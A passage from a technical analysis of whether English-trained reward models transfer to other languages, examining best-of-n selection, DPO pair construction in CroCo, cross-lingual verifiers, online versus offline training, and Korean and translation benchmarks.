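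This is plausible, but it assumes that such errors stay in one language. A word and its translation can have similar hidden vectors, so an English reward model that overvalues "crucial" might also overvalue its Spanish translation. Errors that depend on length or layout would carry over too.

To test the hypothesis, Wu and colleagues measured how well word counts alone predict a reward model's scores. They fitted a linear model with one weight per word, ignoring word order, and computed R², the share of the variation in scores that the linear model explains. R² was 0.65 when the reward model scored its own language and 0.63 when it scored another. The difference is in the predicted direction but very small. Word counts explain most of the variation in both cases, so a foreign reward model's scores depend on the target-language vocabulary almost as much as a native one's. A high R² also does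 not prove that the scores are wrong, because good and bad summaries may use different words.

When target-language reward models served as judges, they preferred the foreign reward models' results to the native ones much less often than PaLM-2-L and GPT-4 did. Wu and colleagues take this as a further sign that the native reward models have errors that the prompted judges don't share. But when a reward model evaluates answers it also selected, its selection has an advantage by construction, whether or not its errors are large.

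The PPO results also don't show the over-optimization that the hypothesis requires. If policies were exploiting the reward models, those that moved furthest should tend to have lower win rates. Wu and colleagues found no clear relationship between KL divergence and win rate, and concluded that they didn't observe over-optimization. Their best candidate for it is the Vietnamese policy trained with the Vietnamese reward model, which had the largest divergence (4.37 nats) and a win rate of only 53.6% when judged by PaLM-2-L. But when GPT-4 was the judge, the same policy's win rate was 61.6%, close to the best result in Vietnamese.

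The published win rates allow a more direct check, which is to compare the average for the six same-language combinations with the average for the 30 others. Each language is the source once and the target once in the first group, and five times each in the second, so differences in the quality of the reward models or the policies affect both averages equally.

| Summarization results | Same language | Different languages |
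|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64, judged by PaLM-2-L | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Best-of-64, judged by GPT-4 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| PPO, judged by PaLM-2-L | 55.8 | 55.7 |
| PPO, judged by GPT-4 | 59.0 | 58.4 |

On average, foreign reward models had no advantage, so the hypothesis may have nothing to explain. When PaLM-2-L judged best-of-64 outputs, the English reward model was also the best for English summaries, where no language mismatch could protect it from being exploited. Its lead in other languages more likely comes from being a better reward model. The hypothesis could still be true if native reward models score the answers more accurately but are easier to exploit, and the two effects happen to cancel out.

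A stronger test would increase n in best-of-n selection and track the win rates for native and foreign reward models. If the hypothesis is right, the native model's win rate should peak at a smaller n than the foreign model's.

### How a modestly accurate reward model can help

The accuracy of these reward models was unimpressive. For summaries, accuracy was the share of individual summaries that a model correctly classified as good or bad. The English model scored between 62.2% and 70.8% in the six languages, while always guessing the more common label would have scored between 52.9% and 67.9%. Human raters often disagree on this task, and Wu and colleagues note that the reward models were close to the level of human agreement.

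Selection from 64 answers can turn a weak signal into a sizable gain. Suppose that quality and score both follow a normal distribution across the answers to one prompt, with correlation ρ. The reward model then ranks a random pair correctly with probability

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

An accuracy of 65% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. The highest of 64 scores averages 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected answer's quality is 0.45 × 2.34 ≈ 1.06 standard deviations above the mean. This answer is better than a random one about 78% of the time.

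The judge makes errors too, which pull the measured win rate towards 50%. The last column assumes a judge that ranks 65% of random pairs correctly, with errors independent of the reward model's.

| Reward model's accuracy on pairs | Selected answer is truly better | Measured win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 59% |
| 65% | 78% | 63% |
| 70% | 85% | 67% |

The measured win rates in this calculation are similar to those in the experiments, though real scores may not follow its assumptions. Small human evaluations can't easily distinguish two reward models because, in the calculation, a five-point difference in accuracy changes the measured win rate by only about four points, well within the margin of error for 100 comparisons.

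Noise alone doesn't explain why reward model accuracy predicted the quality of the resulting policy so poorly in Wu and colleagues' experiments. On German summaries, the English reward model was the least accurate of the six (62.2%) and the German one the most accurate (71.0%). Yet the English model had the highest PaLM-2-L win rate in German with best-of-64 selection.

For each target language, Kendall's tau compares the ranking of the six reward models by accuracy with their ranking by win rate. It is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It averaged 0.1 for both best-of-n and PPO, so accuracy predicted the better of two reward models only about 55% of the time.

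Part of the reason may be how accuracy was measured. Classifying single summaries requires a cut-off between good and bad scores. If German text lowers all of the English model's scores by the same amount, many good German summaries fall below the cut-off and accuracy drops. Best-of-64 is unaffected, because the shift doesn't change the ranking of answers that are all in one language. Measuring accuracy on pairs of summaries of the same document would avoid this problem.

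Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n selection picks the same answer. In PPO, it has the same effect on the objective as doubling the KL penalty, so the policy tends to stay closer to the initial model. If an English-trained reward model's gaps shrink in a low-resource language, as Son and colleagues observed, the model could still be useful for selection but need a smaller KL penalty in PPO.

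Studies in English have also found only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the strength of the policy trained with it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three papers in which more accurate reward models didn't necessarily produce stronger policies. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared scores on its benchmark with results after PPO. Very weak reward models tended to produce weaker policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all gave similarly good results.

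*RewardBench 2* also found that performance fell sharply when the reward model and the policy started from different models, even if the reward model had a top score. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by building both from the same base model. A developer who uses a ready-made English reward model to train an unrelated policy in Turkish therefore faces a mismatch in base model as well as in language, and Wu and colleagues tested only the language mismatch.

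### Choosing among answers in several languages

Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-L*, compared answers across languages, whereas the methods so far compare them within one. They had a policy solve the same mathematics problem in eight languages and used a reward model to choose among the solutions. The reward model is a verifier, which estimates the probability that a solution is correct. They trained it from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 88,000 solutions to school mathematics problems, which Google Translate had translated into the eight languages. It is therefore a multilingual reward model, and its labels come from checking the final answer rather than from human preferences.

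They tested six policies on 250 problems in English, Spanish, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Thai. Every method in the table had eight solutions per problem. The first column gives the average accuracy when all eight are in the same language, and the second gives the accuracy with one solution in each language. The last column gives the share of problems for which at least one of the eight solutions in different languages was correct, which is the highest accuracy that selecting among them could achieve.

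| Policy | One language, average | Eight languages | English only | At least one correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 73.3 | 83.2 | 87.2 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 84.0 | 90.0 | 92.4 |
| Ministral 8B | 76.4 | 87.6 | 91.2 | 93.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.3 | 92.4 | 92.8 | 96.4 |
| Phi-3 7B | 79.5 | 92.8 | 94.0 | 96.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.3 | 77.2 | 83.2 | 88.8 |

Choosing among solutions in different languages beat the single-language average by 7 to 13 points, but that average includes languages in which some policies are very weak, such as Thai, where Aya Expanse reached only 37.2%. Choosing among eight English solutions did better than choosing from the mixed set for all six policies, although two of the differences are around a point or less. Rajaee and colleagues found that mixing languages helped English only when there were fewer samples. With eight samples, a developer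 would do at least as well by generating every solution in English and translating the chosen one for the user.

Choosing among answers in different languages requires scores that are comparable across languages. Adding the same amount to every Thai score does not change the ranking among Thai solutions, but if Thai scores are inflated relative to English ones, the verifier will choose wrong Thai solutions over correct English ones. Training the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions in all eight languages puts its scores on a common scale, which an English-trained preference model lacks.

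Even this common scale may be slightly wrong. Rajaee and colleagues balanced the training data so that half the solutions in each language were correct, but Aya Expanse solves 76.6% of the problems in English and 19.7% in Thai with a single answer. Suppose that the verifier is perfectly calibrated on the balanced data and gives a solution a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying those odds by Aya Expanse's actual odds of success in each language gives a probability of about 93% for an English solution and 50% for a Thai one. The method picks the highest probability without this correction, so it treats the two solutions as equally good.

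An English-trained preference model would need a larger correction. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested tended to give higher scores to answers in languages with less data. If an English-trained model did the same, choosing the highest-scoring answer across eight languages would favour those languages, even if the model ranked answers well within each one.

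## Building preference pairs for direct preference optimization

Labelling preference pairs for DPO is an easier task for a reward model than choosing among answers in several languages, because both answers in a pair can be in the same language. Hong and colleagues labelled such pairs with an English-trained reward model in 2024, using four answers per prompt. In May 2026, *CroCo* did the same with 64 answers per prompt and tested several of the choices involved in building the pairs.

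### From 64 answers to one pair

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers took 20,000 English prompts from Dolci-Instruct-SFT, the instruction data behind the Olmo 3 language models, and machine-translated them into Danish, Dutch, French, German, Italian and Spanish.
2. The policy wrote 64 answers to each prompt in each language, or 1.28 million answers per language.
3. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored every answer.
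4. The highest-scoring answer to a prompt became the chosen one. The rejected one was the answer whose score lay nearest to the mean minus two standard deviations.
5. The policy trained on these pairs with DPO for one epoch.

If the 64 scores for one prompt have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, the rejected answer is the one whose score is closest to 10 − 2 × 3 = 4. If the best answer scores 16.5 and the three worst score 0.5, 3.8 and 5.1, the pair consists of the answers at 16.5 and 3.8. The method avoids extremely low scores because Xiao and colleagues found in 2025 that, in English, rejecting a less extreme answer worked better. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 64 averages 2.3 standard deviations below the mean and the second lowest about 2.0. The rule therefore usually picks one of the two lowest answers, and it makes the most difference when an answer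 is exceptionally bad.

Two of the distortions described earlier also don't change which pair the rule selects. Suppose the reward model halves every score in Danish and then subtracts 3. The mean is now 2, the standard deviation 1.5 and the target −1. The answer that scored 3.8 now scores −1.1 and is still nearest the target, so the pair stays the same. *CroCo* attributes the method's robustness to DPO's dependence on a relative reward gap, but that gap comes from the policy's probabilities. The reward model's scores don't appear in the loss, so only ranking errors can mislabel a same-language pair.

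Even those errors matter less than usual, because the two answers are so far apart. The normal model used earlier for best-of-64 selection gives an estimate of how often the chosen answer is truly better, if it scores 2.34 standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one 2 below:

| Reward model's accuracy on random pairs | Correctly labelled training pairs |
|---|---|
| 60% | 84% |
| 65% | 94% |
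| 70% | 99% |

A reward model that is mediocre in a language could thus still produce mostly correct training pairs. However, the calculation assumes that errors are random. If the reward model overvalues long or heavily formatted answers, picking the highest- and lowest-scoring answers also selects for length and formatting. This reward model has some of this bias even in English. Its accuracy on RM-Bench falls from 91.9% when the better answer has the more elaborate style to 70.1% when the worse one does.

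### The reward model's training data

*CroCo* describes the reward model's preference data as English-only. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain how they built the data but don't state its languages in the main text. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million.

In the first stage, human annotators verified a small set of pairs using search engines and other tools. Language models then labelled similar pairs, with the human judgments as examples. The researchers focused on the kinds of pairs that their current reward model got wrong. This stage produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the rest without human help.

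The description of the data as English-only therefore depends on *CroCo*. Even a small share of other languages could matter, since 1% of the 26 million pairs is 260,000, more than 30 times the size of the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference.

### Results on fixed tasks

The researchers trained two policies, EuroLLM-9B and the 3-billion-parameter Tiny Aya Global (aya-3B). For each of the seven languages, they compared training on pairs in that language with training on data from all seven. This gives 14 settings per policy. They tested the resulting models on EuroEval, a collection of tasks such as reading comprehension, general knowledge and commonsense reasoning.

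EuroLLM improved in 10 of the 14 settings. Its average gain was 0.7 points when trained on one language and 0.4 when trained on all seven. Aya-3B's scores changed little, by between −0.5 and +0.6 points. The table shows gains for Aya-3B in seven of the 14 settings, although the paper's text gives the number as 11.

EuroLLM's largest gain and joint-largest loss each come from a single test. Training on Italian pairs raised its Italian average by 3.6 points because its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, jumped from 52.6 to 62.0. Training on Spanish pairs lowered its Spanish average by 1.3 points because its score on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge, fell from 63.4 to 53.1. Training on all seven languages left both scores within a point of where they started. A change in how the model formats its answers is the more likely cause, since preference training probably didn't add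 or remove that much knowledge.

Gains were steadiest on questions about a given passage. When trained on all seven languages, EuroLLM improved on all six such datasets, by 0.3 to 2.8 points. The metric is word overlap with a reference answer, so better wording could account for some of the improvement.

DPO did much better than supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning EuroLLM on the original dataset's answers in all seven languages lowered its scores by 3.8 to 9.9 points. Fine-tuning it only on the highest-scoring of its own answers changed its scores by −2.7 to +5.0 points, but the same approach lowered aya-3B's scores by 4.5 to 10.5 points. Training on the chosen answers alone was evidently not enough to match DPO, at least with these settings. Supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate 40 times higher than DPO's, so the rejected answers may not explain the whole difference. However, the settings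 came from a sweep, which makes a badly chosen learning rate less likely.

### Results on open-ended prompts

The gains were larger on m-ArenaHard 2.1, which has 498 prompts per language on coding, creative writing and mathematics. Two language models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Magistral-Small-2509, served as judges and compared each policy trained on all seven languages with its original version. The table gives length-controlled win rates, which adjust statistically for such judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

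| Language | EuroLLM, Qwen judge | EuroLLM, Magistral judge | aya-3B, Qwen judge | aya-3B, Magistral judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 58.4 | 55.2 | 66.3 | 53.7 |
| French | 58.3 | 54.4 | 60.1 | 53.5 |
| Spanish | 57.0 | 53.0 | 61.3 | 54.9 |
| German | 56.8 | 54.7 | 62.0 | 53.3 |
| English | 54.9 | 56.9 | 55.5 | 47.4 |
| Italian | 54.5 | 53.9 | 60.7 | 50.4 |
| Danish | 53.8 | 51.1 | 61.0 | 49.3 |
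| Average | 56.2 | 54.2 | 61.0 | 51.8 |

For EuroLLM with the Qwen judge, the standard errors are as large as 2.7 points, so a single win rate can be off by about five points either way. With the same judge, both policies improved in all seven languages, which is better evidence than any single win rate. Aya-3B's gain with this judge was smallest in English, even though the reward model was trained on English, probably because a small policy has more room to improve in other languages.

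The two judges disagree most about aya-3B. *CroCo* points out that Magistral is the less accurate judge, scoring 78.9% on M-RewardBench against Qwen's 90.8%. If both judges erred at random at these rates, Magistral's average should be about 71% as far above 50% as Qwen's. Magistral's average would then be 54.4% for EuroLLM, close to the actual 54.2%, and 57.8% for aya-3B, well above the actual 51.8%.

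Random error alone therefore can't explain why the judges disagree on aya-3B. One possible explanation is that the reward model and the more favourable judge have similar preferences because both come from the Qwen family. A policy trained towards one Qwen model's preferences may score well with another for reasons that people wouldn't share. Weak multilingual ability can't be the whole explanation, since Magistral preferred the original aya-3B in English.

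With Qwen as the judge, EuroLLM's win rate against the stronger Gemma 3 12B was between 10% and 17% before DPO. DPO raised it by at most 4.9 points in any language.

The researchers also trained EuroLLM separately on Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh. DPO improved on the original model in all four and beat both kinds of supervised fine-tuning, with the highest win rates in Galician and Welsh. M-RewardBench covers none of these languages, so there is no comparable measure of the reward model's or the judge's accuracy in them. If the reward model and the judge favour the same superficial features in Maltese, a policy could achieve a higher win rate without writing better Maltese.

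### Could the policy have learned from English pairs alone?

In a control that matters especially for reward transfer, the researchers trained EuroLLM on only English prompts and answers, then compared the results with training on translated prompts and answers in the target language. The table gives the change in EuroEval score from the original model.

| Test language | English pairs | Target-language pairs |
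|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| German | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Spanish | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| French | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Italian | −0.7 | +3.6 |
| Dutch | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Target-language pairs did better than English pairs in four of the six languages: German, French, Italian and Dutch. The paper's text also gives the number as four but lists Danish instead of Dutch, and the table's caption gives it as five. *CroCo* treats this comparison as the most direct evidence that a contrast between two answers survives translation noise. But three of the four advantages are under half a point, and the fourth depends on the unusual Italian MMLU score. Excluding Italian, the average gain was 0.6 points with English pairs and 0.3 with target-language pairs.

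When all the pairs are in English, the reward model scores only English answers, so any improvement in Danish must come from the policy carrying over what it learned. The same is true of EuroLLM's gains in three languages absent from the training data. After training on the other seven, it improved by 0.5 points in Norwegian, 0.4 in Portuguese and 0.2 in Swedish. The EuroEval gains are therefore weak evidence that the reward model itself transfers. The m-ArenaHard gains are larger and could be better evidence, but the paper doesn't use that benchmark to test the policy trained on English pairs.

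### Mixed-language pairs and the language of the prompt

*CroCo* formally describes each pair as two answers in the same language, but its appendices describe pairs from the seven-language dataset in which the chosen and rejected answers can be in different languages. Differences in score between languages matter again for these pairs. If the reward model gave every English answer a bonus, the English answer would usually be chosen over one in another language.

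The researchers found that each language appears at similar rates among the chosen and rejected answers. For EuroLLM, average scores in the seven languages differ by at most about 0.9 points, compared with a standard deviation of about 6 within a language. This rules out a large advantage for English, but it doesn't prove that equally good answers get equal scores. If EuroLLM writes weaker answers in Danish, similar averages would mean that the reward model scores Danish answers too high.

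The researchers also tried writing the prompt in the language of the chosen answer, in a random one of the seven languages, and in the language of the rejected answer. Using the chosen answer's language raised EuroLLM's score in five languages, left Dutch unchanged and lowered Italian by 1.3 points. The other two options each lowered the score in every language except Italian, by as much as 4.7 points in French. Italian rose by 3.6 points with a random language and by 7.3 with the rejected answer's language.

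Most of this can be explained by which answer is in the same language as the prompt. If the prompt and the chosen answer are in French and the rejected answer is in German, DPO teaches the policy to answer in the language of the prompt. If the prompt is in German instead, DPO teaches it to switch languages. The control therefore supports matching the prompt's language to that of the chosen answer. It also suggests that some of what the policy learns from mixed pairs is which language to use, which it can learn without judging quality. Training on same-language pairs from all seven languages would separate this from what the policy learns about quality.

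### Whose answers to score

*CroCo* also tested whether the answers have to come from the policy itself, by repeating the procedure with EuroLLM as the policy and aya-3B's answers as off-policy data. EuroLLM's score rose in eight of 14 settings, compared with ten when it used its own answers. With training on all seven languages, the average gain was 0.2 points instead of 0.4.

The paper concludes that the source of the answers matters, not their quality. The experiment can't separate the two, because aya-3B is a smaller model and its answers received lower scores in every language. The researchers also sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for EuroLLM. A low temperature makes answers to the same prompt more alike, so these pairs probably had less contrast. A fairer test would use off-policy answers from a stronger model, sampled at the same temperature as EuroLLM's.

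None of the controls measures how well the reward model ranks the policy's own answers in each language. M-RewardBench uses answers from other models, and the score distributions show only averages and spread. In a direct test, speakers of each language would compare a few hundred chosen and rejected answers without seeing the scores, but the study includes no human evaluation. It also covers only European languages written in Latin script, which leaves out languages such as Hindi, Hebrew and Persian, in which earlier reward models did poorly.

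### Scoring foreign answers under English instructions

Preference labels can also come from the policy's own English preference training, without a separate classifier. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* used this approach in March 2025. The method starts from Llama-3-8B-SFT-DPO, which had been trained with DPO on the English dataset UltraFeedback. As in any implicit reward model, the score is β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), where π is the model after DPO and π_ref is the model before it. For example, with β = 0.1, an answer whose log-probability rises from −230 before DPO to −200 after it gets a reward of 0.1 × 30 = 3. An answer that rises from −160 to −150 gets a reward of 1. The first answer is preferred because DPO raised its log-probability by more, even though the second is more probable under both models.

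The method's main idea is to change the prompt when scoring. The policy writes ten answers to a Spanish prompt, and the method scores each Spanish answer as if the prompt had been the English original plus an instruction to answer only in Spanish. The researchers also subtract from each score a penalty proportional to the answer's length, adjusted for each language so that chosen and rejected answers are about equally long. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a pair for DPO, which here includes an extra term that keeps the chosen answer probable.

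The researchers compared this with keeping the prompt in the answer's language, which is ordinary zero-shot transfer, and with translating the answer into English. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4, after one round of training on 3,000 prompts per language.

| Scoring method | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2 | 11.3 | 11.1 | 10.2 | 11.6 |
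| Answer translated into English | 18.4 | 8.7 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| Prompt in the answer's language | 19.9 | 12.6 | 11.5 | 10.1 | 15.7 |
| English prompt, untranslated answer | 20.5 | 14.5 | 16.0 | 14.5 | 17.1 |

The gain was 4.1 points in French but close to zero in German and Russian when the prompt was in the answer's language. The English prompt did much better in those two languages, probably because DPO had changed the model's behaviour only on English prompts, so the ratio between the two models is most informative when the prompt is English. Classifier reward models might also benefit from English prompts, but the paper doesn't test them.

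A check of the labels themselves is less convincing. The researchers took 100 pairs per language and measured how often each scoring method agreed with GPT-4o. Averaged over five languages, agreement was 66% for the English prompt, 59% for the prompt in the answer's language and 52% for translation. But the pairs were the best and worst of ten answers as scored with the English prompt. That method was therefore tested on answers it had scored far apart, while the other methods might have given the same answers nearly equal scores. Pairs chosen at random would give a fairer comparison.

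After a second round, in which the improved policy scored new answers, the average win rate over the five languages had risen by 12.72 percentage points, from 13.71% to 26.43%. Answers had also grown by about a third, from about 1,700 to 2,250 characters, so the length-controlled win rate rose less than half as much, by 5.97 points, from 12.27% to 18.24%.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the same model on English, Bengali, Swahili and Thai. After two rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.3% to 23.2% in Thai and from 3.0% to 7.9% in Bengali, but only from 2.6% to 3.2% in Swahili. The Thai and Bengali results extend the evidence beyond Latin script. The small gain in Swahili suggests that the method helps less when all ten of the policy's answers are poor, because even the best of them gives it little to learn from.

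*CroCo* lists a model trained with this method as a baseline and reports that it scores 3.6 to 10.0 points below the original EuroLLM in German, English, Spanish and French. This gap combines the effect of the training method with differences between the underlying models, because the baseline is a finished 8-billion-parameter model and the researchers didn't apply that method to EuroLLM or aya-3B. The baseline's absolute German score is 40.7 whichever of those two policies it is compared with. A fair test would apply this method and *CroCo*'s to the same policy, with the same prompts and number of answers.

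### Offline and online training

The experiments so far use offline training, in which the reward model labels a fixed set of answers before each round. In online training, such as PPO, the policy generates new answers throughout training and the reward model scores them. Online training gives feedback on the policy's current answers, but it also creates more chances to exploit the reward model's errors.

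*CroCo* compared offline and online DPO for EuroLLM on Danish tasks. Offline training gained about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept the gain, while online training stayed within 0.2 points of the original model. The paper suggests that online training amplified the reward model's biases, but it reports no reward curve that could confirm over-optimization. Online training also used 16 answers per prompt instead of 64. The best of 16 averages about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.3 for the best of 64, so the online pairs probably had less contrast. The paper calls the result only suggestive.

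An earlier and larger experiment favoured online training. Dang, Ahmadian and colleagues (*RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, 2024) trained Aya 23 8B, a model for 23 languages, with offline DPO and with RLOO, an online method. RLOO samples several answers to a prompt and raises the probability of each answer that scores above the average of the others. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' answers with the original model's and could call a tie, so the table gives the win rate minus the loss rate, averaged over the 23 languages.

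| Training data | DPO (offline) | RLOO (online) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 prompts, English only | +2.7 | +7.5 |
| 50,000 prompts, five languages | +4.7 | +18.6 |
| 50,000 prompts, 23 languages | +9.9 | +16.0 |
| 230,000 prompts, 23 languages | +11.2 | +16.4 |

The two studies may conflict less than they appear to. In *CroCo*, the offline answers came from the policy itself, while Dang and colleagues took theirs from two other models. Outside English, one answer was a translation of an English answer by Cohere's Command model, and the other came from the more multilingual Command R+. The reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time, so the offline pairs mostly taught the policy to avoid translated-sounding text. RLOO scored the policy's own answers, so it could correct the policy's mistakes. Its advantage may therefore come as much from using the policy's own answers as from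 updating them during training.

It is also unclear whether the experiment involved transfer from English preferences. Dang and colleagues identify the reward model only as Cohere's model of May 2024 and give its RewardBench score, 88.2. They don't name its base model or the languages of its preference data in the main text. The reward model agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 87.9% of English pairs and 87.3% on average across the 23 languages. The difference is small, but many of the non-English pairs may have been easy to judge, if the translated answers were as recognizably worse as those in the training data.

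When the reward model scored only English answers, RLOO's margin in the other 22 languages was still 7.3 points. The policy can evidently apply much of what it learns in English to other languages, as in EuroLLM's English-only training. Adding four more languages raised the margin to 19.4 points in the 18 languages still absent from training.

One of the RLOO runs may also have exploited the reward model. With 230,000 prompts in 23 languages, the policy got worse after half an epoch, whereas every other run performed best at the end of training. Dang and colleagues suggest that more languages and prompts gave the policy more ways to exploit the reward model. They don't report how the reward changed as the win rate fell. Tracking both in each language would show whether over-optimization was the cause and whether it began earlier in languages with less data.

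## Qualities that an English-trained score misses

A policy can get worse without exploiting any error in the reward model if the score omits something readers care about. Most of the tests described so far wouldn't detect this because their labels come from judgments of English text.

### Content, language quality and local fit

The qualities that make an answer good fall roughly into three groups. Content covers whether the answer is correct, relevant and complete, and these properties survive translation. Language quality covers grammar, idiom, register and naturalness. Local fit covers whether the answer suits the place and customs of the person asking. For example, advice to call 911 about chest pain is good in Chicago, but even a perfect translation of it is bad advice in Oslo, where the number for an ambulance is 113.

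English preference pairs often differ in the quality of their content. A solution with a wrong sum ranks below one with the right sum, and the base model may represent the mistake in much the same way in Turkish. The pairs contain far less information about the quality of writing in other languages, because many of the relevant features don't exist in English. Norwegian writes compound nouns as one word, so a coffee cup is a *kaffekopp* and *kaffe kopp* is a spelling mistake. No English pair can compare these two spellings, and training gives no weight to a feature that never varies in the training pairs, even if the base model represents it well.

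Wording copied from English is a particularly difficult case. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) lists typical examples in Norwegian, including *jeg vil se deg neste gang*, a word-for-word version of "I will see you next time". The more fluent phrase is *sees neste gang*. If two answers differed only in this phrase, a Norwegian reader would prefer the one with *sees neste gang*. English preference data can't teach this contrast, because the copied wording is normal in English. An English-trained reward model might even favour the stilted answer if that answer's hidden vector lies closer to those of good English answers, though this is a conjecture.

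English preference pairs can also train a reward model to misjudge whether an answer suits the user's country. If American annotators preferred answers that gave the right emergency number, the model may have learned to prefer 911 rather than the correct number for each country.

The groups partly overlap. The date of an event in Korean history is content, but English preference data probably contains few questions about it. Garbled text is bad in every language, so English pairs in which a garbled answer loses might teach the reward model something about language quality that transfers to other languages.

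### What transfers to Korean

The Korean study *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), which has the same first author as MM-Eval, found both strong transfer and a serious gap. Son, Ko and colleagues wrote 90 prompts on Korean history, food, politics and other local subjects, collected answers from 31 language models, and had 15 native speakers rate them from 1 to 5. They formed 818 pairs from these answers, each with a chosen answer rated above 3 and a rejected one rated 2 or lower.

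The researchers tested four reward models trained only on English preferences. They also used three harder or more controlled sets of pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent, with Korean before English where they tested both.

| Reward model | Ordinary Korean pairs | Planted false facts | Easier exam questions | Hard exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-RM-8B | 90.2 | 38.9 | 76.6 / 81.2 | 17.2 / 19.2 |
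| OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.1 | 42.6 | 75.2 / 73.7 | 19.2 / 34.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-8B | 88.1 | – | 72.3 / 72.9 | 12.1 / 18.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-27B | 81.1 | – | 80.5 / 81.6 | 9.1 / 10.1 |

On ordinary pairs, FsfairX did slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best prompted judge (89.1%). The rating criteria covered cultural accuracy and features of Korean such as honorifics. But the two answers in each pair were far apart in overall quality, and the worse one probably had worse content too, so the result does not necessarily show that the reward models recognize good Korean.

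A regression on the prompted judges supports this reading. After controlling for model size, Son and colleagues found that a judge's score on the English RewardBench helped predict its score on the Korean prompts, while its scores on Korean-language benchmarks added almost nothing to the prediction. If judging the pairs had depended on fine points of Korean, the Korean benchmarks should have helped more.

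The exam questions provide a cleaner test of content because the Korean and English versions are translations of each other, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. On the easier high-school and college questions, the four reward models averaged 76.1% accuracy in Korean and 77.3% in English. On graduate-level science questions, they usually scored the wrong solution higher in both languages. The paper attributes this to the reward models' small size, but a model that simply couldn't tell which solution was correct would be right about half the time. Some feature of the wrong solutions must have raised their scores, and this mistaken preference transferred to Korean along with the useful ones.

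An annotator made the pairs with planted false facts by altering highly rated Korean answers. In one, the annotator changed the start of Japanese colonial rule from 1910 to 1110. The researchers kept 54 pairs, and all three reviewers recognized the error in each. Both reward models tested chose the original answer less than half the time, but the margin of error is about 13 points, so these results are compatible with guessing. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the original 66.7% and 68.5% of the time. When they saw only the altered answer, each pointed out the error in just nine of the 54.

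This failure may have little to do with Korean. The researchers didn't plant errors in English answers, and a reward model could miss a changed date in English too. The altered answer about colonial rule implies that it lasted 835 years, which should look odd even to a reader who knows nothing about Korea. The paper also reports that evaluators miss cultural misrepresentations, but it gives no separate accuracy for them.

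Another problem was that Prometheus 2, a judge fine-tuned mainly in English, tended to favour answers with more English text when the prompts were in Korean.

### Judging translations

The wording itself matters in one M-RewardBench task, which is to choose the better of two translations. Gureja and colleagues took the translations from MAPLE, a dataset in which people rated five translations of each source text from 1 to 6. Easy pairs combine the highest-rated and lowest-rated translations, while hard pairs use two of the remaining three whose ratings are close but at least half a point apart.

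The benchmark has 100 easy and 100 hard pairs for translation between English and German or Chinese, in both directions. URM Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest classifier on the rest of the benchmark, chose correctly in 89–94% of easy pairs and 60–74% of hard ones, depending on the direction. The table gives the accuracies for the two directions out of English, in which the reward model has to judge German or Chinese text.

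| Reward model | Easy, German | Easy, Chinese | Hard, German | Hard, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM Llama 3.1 8B (classifier) | 92 | 94 | 60 | 74 |
| Eurus RM 7B (classifier) | 91 | 96 | 61 | 82 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B (classifier) | 89 | 97 | 58 | 76 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B RM (classifier) | 82 | 96 | 55 | 77 |
| GPT-4o (generative) | 95 | 98 | 61 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (generative) | 95 | 97 | 66 | 84 |

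The worst of five translations often has the wrong meaning or omits something, so a reward model can probably solve many easy pairs from content alone. The hard pairs require a finer judgment, which may concern meaning, wording or both. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so the classifiers' results on hard German pairs are barely distinguishable from guessing. GPT-4o scored only 61% on the same pairs, so the German translations may have been too similar in quality, or the human ratings too noisy, for any evaluator to do much better.

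The Chinese results are clearly above chance. Tülu 2.5 chose the better Chinese translation in 77% of hard pairs, though its accuracy on the rest of the Chinese benchmark was only 65.7%. So these classifiers respond to something in Chinese text that distinguishes a good translation from a slightly worse one.

However, translation only partly tests whether a reward model can judge language quality. The prompt contains the source text, so the model can check a translation's meaning against it, and the human ratings are a single number that may reflect meaning as much as style. A better test would use pairs of translations that people judged equally accurate but not equally natural. Register in a conversation, such as the choice between an informal and a formal "you", also depends on who is speaking to whom, which a source text may not show.

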